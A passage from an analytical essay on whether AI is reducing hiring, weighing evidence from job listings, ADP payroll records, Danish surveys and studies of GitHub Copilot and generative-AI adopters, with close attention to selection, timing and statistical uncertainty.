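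### Four companies that cut listings before staff

LinkUp's *AI Layoffs Show In Job Listings First* argues that active listings at four companies fell weeks or months before each company announced job cuts that it linked to AI.

| Company | Fall in active listings | News of the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Block (payments) | About 330 to 65, late February 2026 | 26 February 2026 |
| Oracle (software) | About 4,500 to under 800, late February 2026 | Press reports on 5 March, termination emails on 31 March |
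| Coinbase (cryptocurrency) | About 580 to 110, from June 2025 into 2026 | 5 May 2026 |
| Sprout Social (marketing software) | About 60 to 5, from July 2025 to mid-2026 | July 2026 |

Block's job listings gave almost no warning, because they collapsed around the time of the announcement. Oracle's gave roughly a week's warning before the press reported the story. Listings at Coinbase and Sprout Social gave much earlier warning, but they fell so gradually that it's hard to say when an observer should have become worried.

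LinkUp calls the four "example companies" and doesn't say how it chose them. All four had announced layoffs by the time LinkUp wrote about them. LinkUp doesn't count the companies whose listings fell just as far but that then laid nobody off, so readers can't work out how often the warning is right. Suppose 50 of 1,000 companies will announce layoffs within six months, and listings halve beforehand at 40 of those 50 but also at 190 of the other 950. The signal would identify 80% of the companies that announce layoffs, but only 40 of its 230 warnings, or 17%, would be correct.

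A fall in listings doesn't identify the cause either. Uber's active US listings dropped 54% in the five months before it announced 3,300 job cuts in September 2026, according to LinkUp's *Uber's Hiring Fell 54% Before It Announced a Single Job Cut*. Axios' *Uber to cut 10% of workforce* (2026) notes that Uber didn't cite AI, and its chief executive spoke of removing layers and simplifying teams. Uber's openings had also fallen from 1,530 to 1,290 within days in August 2019, three years before ChatGPT and about a month before it laid off 435 people, according to Business of Business. One analyst thought Coinbase made its cuts because of the slump in cryptocurrency and used AI as a convenient explanation.

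Layoffs are the wrong outcome for judging whether job postings reveal that AI is taking over work. If a company stops advertising jobs because AI does the work, and then shrinks through resignations, as the invoice company does, a test of LinkUp's claim would count it as a false alarm. A researcher would need to know what happened to the work to distinguish this company from one with weak sales, and job postings don't include that information.

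### Why adverts are a poor count of hires

Job adverts can stay up after hiring stops. Some employers leave them up with no real intention of hiring, since this costs almost nothing. Others want someone but keep putting off the decision.

Revelio tries to measure the discrepancy by calculating postings per hire. It matches each posting to people who joined the same company from outside, in the same state, role and seniority level, during the month of the posting or the next five months. It then takes the ratio over 12 months. Revelio Labs' *Ben Zweig on CNBC* (2026) reports more than five postings for each hire, after six years of increases.

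The July 2026 tracker labels the increase "+264% yoy" (year on year), which is hard to believe because it implies only about 1.4 postings per hire in mid-2025. Revelio Labs' *Ghost Jobs* (2023) had already reported more than two postings per hire in 2023, up from about 1.3 in 2018. A rise of 264% fits the whole period since 2018 far better than it fits one year.

If postings per hire go from two to five, a company can keep its adverts steady while its hiring falls by 60%. The official figures show a milder change. Indeed Hiring Lab (2025) reports that employers hired at the same monthly rate of 3.5% in early 2014 and in the three months to April 2025, but the job opening rate rose from 3.0% to 4.4%, or about 47% more openings for each hire. Revelio's ratio isn't a count of fake adverts, because it leaves out jobs that went to existing staff and relies on new recruits updating their online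 profiles, although Revelio tries to correct for late updates.

Job adverts can also understate hiring, because one advert may lead to several hires. Revelio Labs' *When Job Postings Don’t Mean Hires* reports that in late 2021 there were nearly seven new IT project managers for every advert, partly because many of them got the job by word of mouth. An employer that recruits seven people through one advert can cut back to three without changing the number of adverts.

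When employers fill vacancies from inside, job postings can fall in a different department from the one where AI has taken over work. *More Applicants, Fewer Hires* (2026), from the personnel-software company BambooHR, reports that companies now fill a greater share of roles this way. In the earlier example of the payments unit, AI left 44 people without enough work while the rest of the team was recruiting 160. If the employer retrains the 44 for those vacancies, it needs 44 fewer outside recruits, and the missing adverts are for jobs that AI hasn't touched.

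### What the wording adds

An employer can keep advertising for invoice clerks while changing what the clerks do. Counting the adverts would miss this, but their wording may show it.

Wang and colleagues used one language model to extract three to ten tasks from each advert and another to assess whether current AI tools could at least halve the time each task takes. A task scores 1 if an ordinary AI tool could achieve this, 0.5 if the tool would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. Tasks that need specialised skills count double. An advert for a shop assistant scored 0.07 and one for a technical consultant 0.87. Because old and new adverts were judged by the same standard, improvements in AI alone don't change the score. The average peaked at 0.415 in early 2022, fell to 0.378 in 2023 and then partly recovered.

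They split the change since 2021 into parts. For example, suppose half of all adverts are for clerks, who score 0.6, and half are for warehouse staff, who score 0.1, so the average is 0.35. Later, only 40% are for clerks, and their adverts have dropped some routine duties and score 0.5, so the average is 0.26. The smaller share of adverts for clerks would alone have lowered the average by 0.05, and so would the rewritten duties. These effects overlap by 0.01 because the new duties apply to a smaller share of adverts, so the total fall is 0.09.

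In the real data, from the third quarter of 2023 onwards, shifts in which jobs employers advertised accounted for 52% of the movement. Changes in duties within the same occupation, industry and level of seniority accounted for 39.5%, and the overlap between the two accounted for the remaining 8.5%. For junior jobs, changes in duties alone accounted for 18% and the overlap for 22%.

This partly answers the objection about interest rates. When Wang and colleagues made the comparison only within industries, the shift between jobs was smaller but still present, and the change in duties was almost the same. Higher interest rates can explain why a bank advertises for fewer analysts, but it's less obvious why they would make the bank ask the remaining analysts to do different things.

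The effect is small, though, with average exposure falling from 0.404 before ChatGPT to 0.389 after it. Adverts also list what employers ask for, which may differ from what recruits end up doing. If a personnel department starts drafting its adverts with AI, their wording could change across the whole company while the jobs stay the same.

Requirements can also rise while the job title stays the same. Fortune (2026) reports that the accounting firm PwC analysed more than a billion postings and found that entry-level adverts in occupations highly exposed to AI increasingly require judgement and leadership. Beginners usually learn these skills on the job. The New York Fed's comparison still counts such an advert as junior, even if no beginner could get the job.

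### What postings can show

Job postings are a fast sign that an individual firm's hiring plans have changed. The sign is strongest when new adverts for one function stay near zero for months while the firm's sales hold up and it keeps recruiting for other functions. Even then, the firm may be filling the posts with its own staff or outsourcing the work. An outsider would have reason to ask about AI, but only the firm's records of approved vacancies, hires and workload can show whether AI is taking over the work.

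Job adverts can show that demand for an occupation is falling, but the evidence so far can't separate the effect of AI from that of interest rates or the retreat from remote work. It would be more persuasive if, within the same industry, adverts for tasks AI has just learned to do fell behind other adverts after years of moving in parallel. The wording of adverts is the most promising place to look, because employers who still hire for an occupation but drop particular duties from the advert provide better evidence that AI is taking over work than employers who simply hire less.

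We can learn almost nothing about absorption from the total number of job adverts in the economy. *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (Liu and Webber, 2026) found no reduction in postings in industries or firms that use more AI, but Liu and Webber caution that their totals could miss changes in particular occupations. Fewer than 10% of vacancies are in occupations that score 0.4 or more on the New York Fed's measure. If adverts for all of those occupations fell by a fifth, the national total would drop by less than 2%, which is under half the rise in LinkUp's count of new listings in October 2025 alone.

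## Do payroll records show fewer young people being taken on?

Payroll records list the people an employer pays, so they aren't distorted by job adverts that stay online after hiring has stopped. ADP, the largest American payroll company, handles pay for firms with over 26 million workers. In its records, employment of people aged 22 to 25 has fallen since late 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown in the rest. Economists disagree about how much of this change is due to AI.

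### Why beginners should feel it first

Suppose 80 of the people in the 1,000-person team are aged 22 to 25. In a year, 20 of them turn 26 and another 20 resign, so the employer must hire 40 people of that age to keep the number at 80. If it hires only 30, the ten missing hires shrink the young group by 12.5% and the whole team by 1%. An older group would shrink much more slowly, because most of its members were hired years ago and others age into it.

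Any slowdown in hiring can reduce youth employment, whatever the cause. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) blames young Americans' troubles on a "low-hire, low-fire" labour market in which firms create few vacancies. In Canada, *The Weakest Link* attributes more than 89% of the recent rise in youth unemployment to weak hiring rather than job losses, but it doesn't examine AI exposure. Falling youth employment is therefore weak evidence of AI's effect unless researchers compare young people in jobs exposed to AI with young people in other jobs.

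AI may also be especially good at beginners' work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish *codified* knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, from *tacit* knowledge, which comes from practice. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge, which language models can also acquire because they learn from text. The economists find that employment has fallen among young workers in occupations that depend on codified knowledge, and has grown faster among experienced workers in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge.

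### What the ADP records show

The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* follows a fixed set of ADP's client firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues split occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89% of its starting level instead of 110%). There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

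Earlier versions of the study reported a gap of 13% and then 16%, but they calculated it differently. Under the current method, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and widened by four points over the next eleven months.

The older calculation adjusted for shocks to whole firms. If an insurer has a bad year and hires a fifth fewer young people for every kind of job, from claims handlers to cleaners, a raw comparison would count most of that cut as a loss of jobs exposed to AI, because insurers employ far more claims handlers than cleaners. The adjusted calculation compares claims handlers with cleaners in the same firm and month, and counts only the extra fall among claims handlers. This is a better test of AI's role. However, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that since they improved their data processing, the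 adjusted estimates still point the same way but depend more on choices of method.

The gap comes from hiring. Young workers have been leaving their jobs less often since 2022, and this drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. Hiring rates in the two groups diverged. If AI is the cause, employers are avoiding hires, as the invoice company did, and layoff counts would not include those avoided hires.

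The shortfall among young workers in exposed occupations barely shows in total employment, which rose by about 6% in the ADP sample. Even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, employment grew by about 4%. People aged 22 to 25 held only about 7% of the jobs in November 2022, and 57% of those jobs were in the two most exposed groups. Exposed young workers therefore held about 4% of all jobs in the sample, and their shortfall is less than 1% of all jobs.

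Stanford and ADP now update a public dashboard monthly. In August, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) put the yearly change in employment since ChatGPT's release, for ages 22 to 25, at −3.8% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and +2.0% in the least exposed fifth. The dashboard's October 2026 edition also gives separate rates for women and men.

| Ages 22 to 25 | Most exposed fifth | Least exposed fifth | Difference |
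|---|---|---|---|
| Women, per year since November 2022 | −4.5% | +1.3% | 5.8 points |
| Women, past year | −5.4% | −3.6% | 1.8 points |
| Men, per year since November 2022 | −2.5% | +2.7% | 5.2 points |
| Men, past year | −3.1% | +1.1% | 4.2 points |

The decline in exposed jobs has sped up for both sexes. But young women have also been losing ground in the least exposed jobs, so the gap between the two groups of jobs grew by less than two points in the past year, compared with nearly six in an average year. For young women, at least, the recent weakness extends well beyond jobs that AI can do. However, the least exposed fifth holds only 6.4% of the sample's jobs, so problems in a few occupations could account for the losses there.

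ADP's clients in the sample are also larger than typical American firms and employ more people in exposed occupations. The gap is smaller in the government's household surveys, partly because the Census Bureau recently changed how it weights one of them. Government administrative data match ADP's more closely. Lee Tucker of the Census Bureau found that early-career hiring fell in exposed industries right after ChatGPT's release, although some of the decline may have begun earlier.

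### The Danish records

ADP's payroll records show whom a firm employs but not whether it uses AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses data on both. Working with Statistics Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard invited 115,000 workers to each of two surveys, in late 2023 and late 2024. The second was answered by 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces, in eleven highly exposed occupations including office clerks, accountants, customer support staff and software developers. The researchers matched the answers to government records of each person's monthly earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

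The study uses *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change over time in one group with the change in another. If hours rise 3% among people who use chatbots and 3% among similar people who don't, the estimated effect is zero, whatever else was happening in the economy. The estimates for earnings and hours centre on zero and rule out average effects larger than 2%. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use hired, lost and employed people, including young people, at the same rates as other workplaces.

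Early-career employment in occupations exposed to AI fell in Denmark, as it did in the United States, but the firms that had adopted chatbots weren't responsible for the fall. If chatbots were replacing beginners, the decline should have been steeper where employers encouraged chatbot use.

This is strong evidence against a large effect in Denmark by the end of 2024, but weaker evidence about what has happened since. The comparison also doesn't cleanly separate workplaces affected by AI from unaffected ones. Even where employers offered no encouragement, tools or training, about 40% of workers had used chatbots at work and 7% used them daily, compared with 93% and 28% where employers offered all three. A firm that hasn't adopted AI might also stop hiring beginners because it expects to adopt it, which is the anticipatory disinvestment that *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts. The comparison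 would then wrongly count that firm as unaffected.

The surveys also suggest why hiring might not have changed yet. When staff fill the time they save with other work, their employer has no obvious post to leave vacant. Among chatbot users, 85% said they put the time they saved into other tasks. At workplaces that promoted AI, about 17% of users had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output.

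### The changing mix of occupations

If AI were taking over work on a large scale, people should be moving out of exposed occupations across the economy. The Budget Lab at Yale and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, tested this by measuring how the *occupational mix* changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The occupational mix is the share of workers in each occupation. If clerks go from 10% of workers to 8% and nurses from 5% to 7%, for example, the mix has shifted by two percentage points.

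According to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now*, the mix of jobs had been changing slightly faster than it did when computers and the internet arrived, but the faster change began before ChatGPT. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had barely moved, and unemployed people weren't coming from increasingly exposed occupations. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that in 2026 the Budget Lab again found little relationship between exposure and total employment, as did a follow-up by Martha Gimbel, Joshua Kendall and Ryan Nunn that allowed for underlying differences between exposed and other occupations.

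*What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 brief from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, finds that unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed.

None of this contradicts the ADP results. In that sample, the two most exposed groups of occupations held 66% of all jobs in November 2022. Removing the missing young workers, who make up less than 1% of the total, lowers that share to about 65.7%. If they all found work in less exposed occupations instead, it would fall to about 65.1%. Either change, spread over three and a half years, would be hard to detect in a measure of the whole labour market. Brookings concedes that its method could miss such changes, comparing them to "a small fire starting on the stove".

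Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* says that the evidence on AI's current effects is inconclusive and that claims of harm to particular groups of workers are premature.

### Other reasons for the gap

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell 17.9 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth. The figure comes from a second set of ADP clients, whose records go back to 2018. Brynjolfsson and colleagues then repeated the comparison, allowing for other differences between the occupations. As a rough rule, chance alone could explain any gap smaller than twice its standard error.

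| Allowing for | Gap (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 4.1 |
| Working from home | 15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of college graduates | 9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.7 |

**Interest rates.** Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) point out that almost half of the fall in young people's employment in AI-exposed occupations had happened by June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release. Few firms could have reorganised their work around AI that quickly, whereas the Federal Reserve had been raising interest rates for over a year. But *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that exposed occupations are on average less sensitive to interest rates than others. Construction, for instance, is very sensitive to them and barely exposed to AI. The gap also kept widening long after rates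 peaked. The paper's measure of sensitivity covers broad occupations and workers of all ages, so it could miss, for example, a start-up that stopped hiring junior analysts when it lost funding.

Pandemic over-hiring is a poor explanation for the gap, which was still growing in 2026. Some employers recruited too many people in 2021 and have been correcting for it since, which may explain why some companies froze recruitment in 2023. But if over-hiring explained the gap, young workers in exposed occupations should have fallen back to their pre-pandemic position and stopped there. In ADP's longer records, they were already roughly back at that position by November 2022 and have since dropped well below it.

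From 2022, US companies could no longer deduct the whole cost of developing software from their taxable income in the year they paid for it. They had to spread the deduction over five years, or fifteen for work done abroad. A firm that earned $1 million and spent all of it on American developers could deduct only $100,000 in the first year, so it owed $189,000 in federal tax despite making no profit. This gave companies a good reason to hire fewer developers. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic work in July 2025.

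The tax rule can explain only part of the pattern. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations. Employment of young customer service workers has also dropped, though the rule doesn't cover their pay. Early-career employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, where the rule doesn't apply to employers.

Remote work makes it harder to train beginners, so employers may prefer experienced people for jobs done from home. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that this could explain the falling share of juniors among new hires in jobs exposed to AI. But in the ADP payroll data, remote work accounts for little of the gap.

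Education accounts for about half of the gap, and what remains after all three adjustments could be due to chance. Demand for graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may do the kind of work that employers hire graduates for. In the second case, adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap among jobs that don't require a degree, which favours the second explanation but doesn't confirm it.

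Some of the decline clearly started before AI could have caused it. With the adjustment for shocks to whole firms, the decline among exposed young workers becomes notable only in 2024. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that other causes probably explain at least part of the earlier decline. The 19% figure counts from November 2022, so it includes that earlier decline and probably overstates AI's effect.

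The researchers also argue that interest rates, education and remote work wouldn't naturally produce a gap among the young alone. But as the 1,000-person team showed, anything that makes employers hire less hurts young workers first, so the age pattern is weaker evidence that AI is the cause than it looks. The researchers' better evidence is that the declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI rather than work on them with it, which none of the rival explanations predicts.

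Taken together, the evidence makes AI a plausible cause of part of the gap since 2024. It doesn't establish how large a part.

### Slow change and no change look alike

*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, November 2026) looked for AI's effect in whole industries. Both authors work at micro1, which recruits experts to help train AI models. The first margin is the staffing of existing businesses, which can shrink as soon as a technology saves labour. The second is new activities, which take years to add jobs to payrolls. Firms that first took on staff in 1978 or later held 42% of American payroll jobs by 1998. But in the industries most exposed to automation, the older firms had fallen behind by 1982, well before newer ones made up the difference.

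Esposito and Zhang used government records of jobs gained and lost at individual workplaces in 72 industries, from the end of 2022 to the first quarter of 2026. On average, existing workplaces lost jobs equal to 13.6% of their industry's 2019 employment, while new workplaces added more jobs than that. This pattern is normal, and the losses were no faster than between 2019 and 2022. Industries one standard deviation above average in exposure to language models lost a further 1.1 percentage points, but with a standard error of 1.9, this difference is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Job gains at new workplaces showed no pattern by exposure either.

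With a standard error that large, true job loss in the more exposed industries could be anywhere from nearly five points greater to about two and a half points smaller than in the less exposed ones. If the difference kept growing at the same pace and the standard error stayed the same, the difference wouldn't be statistically clear until about 2034.

Their economic model suggests that even a real effect could be this hard to see. In the model, AI makes computing 50% more efficient and new projects easier to start, but existing businesses need time to find customers for the extra output. If the efficiency gain arrives all at once, paid hours drop by 4.6% immediately. If it spreads over seven years, roughly the pace at which people have taken up AI, hours fall by at most 0.23%, reaching that low after nearly four years and returning to normal after about seven. In the United States, 0.23% equals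 about 370,000 of the country's 160 million jobs, or about 8,000 a month while hours are falling, which could be too few to distinguish from ordinary revisions to the payroll figures.

The industry figures rule out a sudden, large loss of work to AI. They can't distinguish a slowly spreading effect from no effect, because both are consistent with the records. The exact numbers depend on the model's assumptions, including how fast businesses expand and how people respond to higher incomes, but whatever the assumptions, an effect smaller than the standard error of 1.9 points would be indistinguishable from zero.

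Esposito and Zhang expect a slow effect to appear first within occupations and in the hiring of beginners for exposed jobs, and only later in industry payrolls. The ADP gap fits this, but it also fits a hiring slump that happens to be worse in office jobs. A general recovery in hiring would help distinguish the two explanations. If the slump is the cause, firms should take on beginners for exposed jobs along with everyone else, and the gap should narrow. If AI is taking over the work, the gap should keep widening within the same firms and industries while other entry-level hiring recovers, and payrolls in the more exposed industries should then begin to lag.

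## Does hiring fall when a firm adopts AI?

A study of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot includes a list of which firms use the tool, information missing from ADP's payroll records. It found that large firms hired fewer junior programmers after adopting Copilot, while departures stayed about the same.

### Why adopters are hard to compare with other firms

Comparing firms that have adopted AI with firms that haven't raises a *selection* problem. Firms choose whether to adopt, and those that adopt early tend to be growing already, so growth that began before a firm had AI can look like a result of it.

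*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) compares companies that adopted Copilot with those that didn't, in a sample of 5,414 large companies. In September 2022, a few months before businesses could buy Copilot, the later adopters averaged 10,754 employees, compared with 4,218 at the rest. The adopters' headcount had grown by 10.5% in a year, about twice as fast as the others'.

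The same data can suggest that AI cuts jobs or creates them, depending on whether we measure hiring or headcount. Relative to other firms, eventual adopters' technical hiring fell about 10% after November 2022, but their technical headcount rose about 7%. Neither figure isolates Copilot's effect, because both result from the 2021 technology boom. Adopters had recruited unusually heavily, so their hiring had further to fall when the boom ended, but the people they recruited mostly stayed, which kept headcount high.

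*Firms' GitHub Copilot adoption and labor market outcomes for software engineers*, by four researchers at LinkedIn and GitHub, links adoption to a 3% to 5% higher monthly probability of hiring software engineers, mostly because of entry-level hires. It covers tens of thousands of companies over six years, according to Probabl's *How AI coding assistants are reshaping enterprise demand for skills*, an interview with one of the researchers. Selection may explain this association too, since companies that are expanding their software teams may buy more software tools.

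### Using contract dates to separate cause from growth

Lindsey Raymond of MIT and Eleanor Dillon of Microsoft Research needed firms that adopted Copilot at different times for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans, so they relied on differences in the firms' purchasing calendars.

All 5,414 companies already paid for GitHub Enterprise, a platform where software teams store and check their code. About once a year, each company's purchasing staff meet GitHub's sales representatives to review the contract. GitHub began selling Copilot to businesses in January 2023. Raymond and Dillon used the review dates that GitHub had on file the month before, which came from the companies' existing contracts.

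The dates matter because a large company's legal, security and finance teams have to approve a new tool, and a contract review already brings them together. A company with a review in February 2023 had an easy chance to buy Copilot nine months before a similar company with a review in November. Among companies that hadn't yet bought it, about 4% did so in each month before their review, and the rate jumped in the month of the review. A year after their reviews, companies were about 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than companies still waiting for theirs.

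Companies with early reviews had similar hiring rates, industries and mixes of staff to those with late reviews. They were larger, because GitHub's salespeople had signed up their biggest customers early in the year. Allowing for different trends by size and industry barely changed the results.

Raymond and Dillon matched GitHub's licence records to Revelio's data from online career profiles for January 2021 to June 2025. The matched companies employ 1.6 million technical workers in the United States, about 38% of the country's programming workforce. Microsoft owns GitHub, so it has an interest in the findings, but it isn't obvious which result would suit it, because customers like to hear that a tool saves labour and the public may not.

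### Why the fall is both 7.6% and 29%

Twelve months after their reviews, companies were hiring 7.6% fewer technical workers a month than companies still waiting for theirs. This figure is an average across all the companies that had a review, including those that would have bought Copilot anyway and those that didn't buy it. The review changed whether a company bought Copilot in only about one case in five. If hiring at the rest was unaffected, the whole fall came from that fifth, where hiring must have fallen by several times the average.

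To estimate how much, Raymond and Dillon divide the review's effect on hiring by its effect on adoption. Using quarterly data, a year after the review:

effect of adopting = −0.073 ÷ 0.215 = −0.34

The effects on hiring are in logarithms, so a change of −0.073 is a 7% fall, the quarterly counterpart of the 7.6%, and −0.34 is a 29% fall. The 29% applies only to companies that adopted because of the review. Enthusiastic companies that bought Copilot as soon as they could may have responded differently.

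Dividing by a small number also magnifies the uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 61% fall to a 9% rise, so the 29% figure alone isn't enough to show that hiring fell. The 7.6% monthly gap is stronger evidence, because chance alone would seldom produce one that large, but the 7% quarterly estimate isn't statistically significant by the usual test. The division would also magnify any effect the reviews had on hiring for reasons besides Copilot. If they reduced hiring by 1% for such a reason, the estimated effect of adoption would be wrong by nearly five percentage points.

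### Why headcount and layoffs don't show it

Before Copilot, the average company hired about 55 technical workers a quarter. A 29% fall reduces that to 39. The difference of 16 hires is less than 0.2% of an average workforce of about 8,300. As with the 1,000-person team, a large fall in hiring barely changes the number of staff.

The fall in hiring is hard to detect in headcount even when only technical staff are counted. The average company has 823 technical staff and hires 17.7 a month, so a 7.6% fall in hiring means 1.35 fewer hires a month, or about 2% of technical staff over a year. Raymond and Dillon estimate a similar fall in technical headcount, 1.6%, but the margin of error is about 3.5 points, so the estimate is indistinguishable from no change. They calculate that at this rate the gap would take about two years to become statistically clear.

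Departures didn't change detectably either. The study counts resignations and layoffs together and rules out an increase of more than about 12%. A smaller rise in layoffs could have gone undetected, but the finding that hiring fell holds either way. Layoff notices and announced job cuts would not have shown that fall.

A year after the review, companies had 14% fewer technical positions open, and job adverts stayed up for about as long as before. If companies had wanted the same number of people but struggled to find them, the adverts should have stayed up longer. This suggests that employers opened fewer positions, although the 14% is a rough estimate and could be due to chance.

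### The missing hires are junior programmers

Raymond and Dillon used a language model to read job descriptions from before Copilot's launch and estimate how much of each job consisted of writing, testing or explaining code. The average was 47% for software engineers and 5% for design engineers, who mostly work on physical products. The researchers then split each of eight technical roles into junior and experienced positions.

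Junior hiring fell only in the four most coding-heavy of the eight roles. Experienced hiring showed no such pattern. Among companies that adopted because of the review, hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%, with a confidence interval from a 72% fall to a rise of about 1%. Before Copilot, 72% of junior technical recruits started in one of the coding-heavy roles. The estimates imply that adoption cuts that share to 52%.

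The amount of coding in a role and its seniority predicted the fall in hiring only in combination. This is a problem for exposure scores, which usually give a whole occupation one number. A single score for software engineers would combine junior positions, where hiring fell sharply, with experienced ones, where it didn't clearly fall.

The likely reason is that a junior programmer's tasks are easy to separate from the rest of the job. A manager can describe a small piece of code, assign it to someone and check the result. Experienced engineers also write code, but they have to decide how the system should fit together and answer for it when it breaks. In experiments, AI often speeds up beginners the most, but an employer may respond by hiring fewer of them.

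A senior engineer might also use Copilot for work that would once have gone to a new recruit, which would be absorption in the strict sense. The study doesn't show whether this happened, because it has no data on who does which tasks. It also doesn't show whether managers were reacting to time already saved or to savings they expected.

Companies became choosier about experienced software engineers, though they hired about as many. The new recruits had on average 1.3 more years since their first degree and were 4.7 percentage points more likely to hold a postgraduate degree. Hiring in India didn't appear to rise, which suggests the companies weren't moving the work abroad, but the estimates for India are very imprecise.

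### Could the reviews themselves have reduced hiring?

If contract reviews coincided with annual budget cuts, hiring would fall after a review with or without Copilot. Raymond and Dillon therefore ran a *placebo test*, which looks for an effect where there shouldn't be one. They moved each review date back a year, to before Copilot was on sale, and found no statistically clear change in hiring.

This test is limited because it covers only two quarters after each review, and the effect of the real reviews appears mainly in the third and fourth. Two quarters after the placebo reviews, technical hiring was about 3% lower, compared with 5% after the real ones, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero. The test is more reassuring for junior software engineers, whose hiring barely changed after the placebo reviews.

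Accountants are a better check because nearly all the companies employ them, and a general freeze on hiring office staff should have reduced their recruitment too. Hiring of accountants didn't fall after the reviews. Hiring in technical roles with little coding didn't fall either, which makes a cut to the whole IT budget an unlikely explanation. Any other explanation would have to account for why hiring fell mainly among juniors in coding jobs, and why the fall began some months after a date in GitHub's sales calendar.

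### How much of the hiring slump is due to Copilot?

Technical hiring fell even at companies that never bought Copilot, from 2.7% of staff a month in January 2022 to 1.8% in December 2024. Across the companies in Raymond and Dillon's calculation, average hiring fell 29%, from 55.3 people a quarter in 2022 to 39.2 in 2024. By coincidence, this matches the estimated effect of adopting Copilot, but the average includes companies that never adopted it.

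The share of the slump due to Copilot depends on which companies the estimates apply to.

| Assumption | Hires lost per company per quarter | Share of the slump |
|---|---|---|
| All companies respond like the average reviewed company | 1.7 | 10% |
| Only companies that adopted because of the review cut hiring | About 3 | 19% |
| All adopters cut hiring as much as those companies did | 8.1 | 51% |

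Raymond and Dillon conclude that wider shocks explain at least half of the fall since 2022. Possible causes include higher interest rates, the end of the pandemic hiring boom and tax changes, but the method can't separate their effects. The "at least" is less certain than the rest of the conclusion because it assumes that the companies quickest to buy Copilot cut hiring no more than those that waited for a review. Raymond and Dillon acknowledge that the early buyers could have cut more.

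Even so, a comparison that credits AI with the whole decline in programmer hiring is probably wrong by a factor of two or more.

### Finding adopters through their job adverts

Few researchers have access to software companies' sales records, so Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used job adverts to identify firms adopting AI. They looked for firms advertising for a "GenAI integrator", someone hired to build generative AI into the company's work. They searched 199 million American job adverts for AI-related words and used a language model to identify 131,845 integrator posts among the results. By March 2025, 10,433 of the 281,111 firms in their sample had placed at least one.

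In the six quarters after the end of 2022, junior employment at these adopters fell by about 9% relative to other firms. Senior employment kept growing faster than at other firms, as it had since 2015. The junior decline came from reduced hiring, as in the Copilot study, and junior departures fell.

Hosseini and Lichtinger put the drop in junior hiring at firms that adopt AI at about 80%, which is probably much too high. They divide a drop of 4.0 hires a quarter by an average of 5.06, but that average seems to cover all the firms, and adopters are about five times larger than the rest. Adopters hire about 30 people a quarter, roughly half of them junior, so four fewer junior hires is a fall of about 27%.

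The selection problem is harder to rule out here than in the Copilot study, because a firm has to be recruiting before it can advertise for an integrator. The timing also makes the result harder to interpret, because junior employment at eventual adopters began falling in early 2023, but only about 500 of the 10,433 had advertised for an integrator by the end of 2022. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut junior hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon, which would be another case of anticipatory disinvestment. A slump that hit this type of firm especially hard would produce much the same pattern.

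The researchers reply that junior employment had followed similar paths at adopters and other firms from 2015 to 2022, and that adopters hadn't reacted more strongly to earlier interest-rate shocks. They also lined firms up by the date of their first integrator advert and found no gap in the two years before it and an 8% fall in junior employment two years after. This is better evidence that adoption had an effect. But if eventual adopters as a group were already losing juniors in early 2023, firms that first advertised in 2024 should show some decline before their advert, unless the earliest adopters account for most of the initial fall.

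The method also puts many AI users in the comparison group. Fewer than 4% of the firms count as adopters, while 40% of service firms in the New York Fed's region said in 2025 that they used AI. If firms in the comparison group were also hiring fewer juniors because of AI, the study would understate the effect.

### Why Revelio finds growth

Revelio Labs identifies adopters the same way, using its own version of the same data, but appears to find the opposite. In its July 2026 tracker, it reports that headcount at adopting firms has grown 27% more than at other firms since October 2022. The difference is 31% for senior staff and 6% for juniors.

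Much of the disagreement disappears when senior and junior staff are counted separately, because both sources find strong growth in senior staff at firms that adopted AI. Revelio also acknowledges that these firms were growing faster before they adopted it. Its comparison adjusts only for the month, so the 27% includes whatever growth they would have had without AI.

One source therefore shows a 6% relative gain for juniors, and the other shows a 9% relative loss. Revelio's figures run more than a year longer, and new firms join its group once they hire enough to qualify. A firm that does well is more likely to advertise for an AI specialist eventually, so a longer period may add more successful firms to the adopters. Hosseini and Lichtinger left out about 800 of the largest firms, but this probably doesn't explain the difference, since their main results held when they put those firms back.

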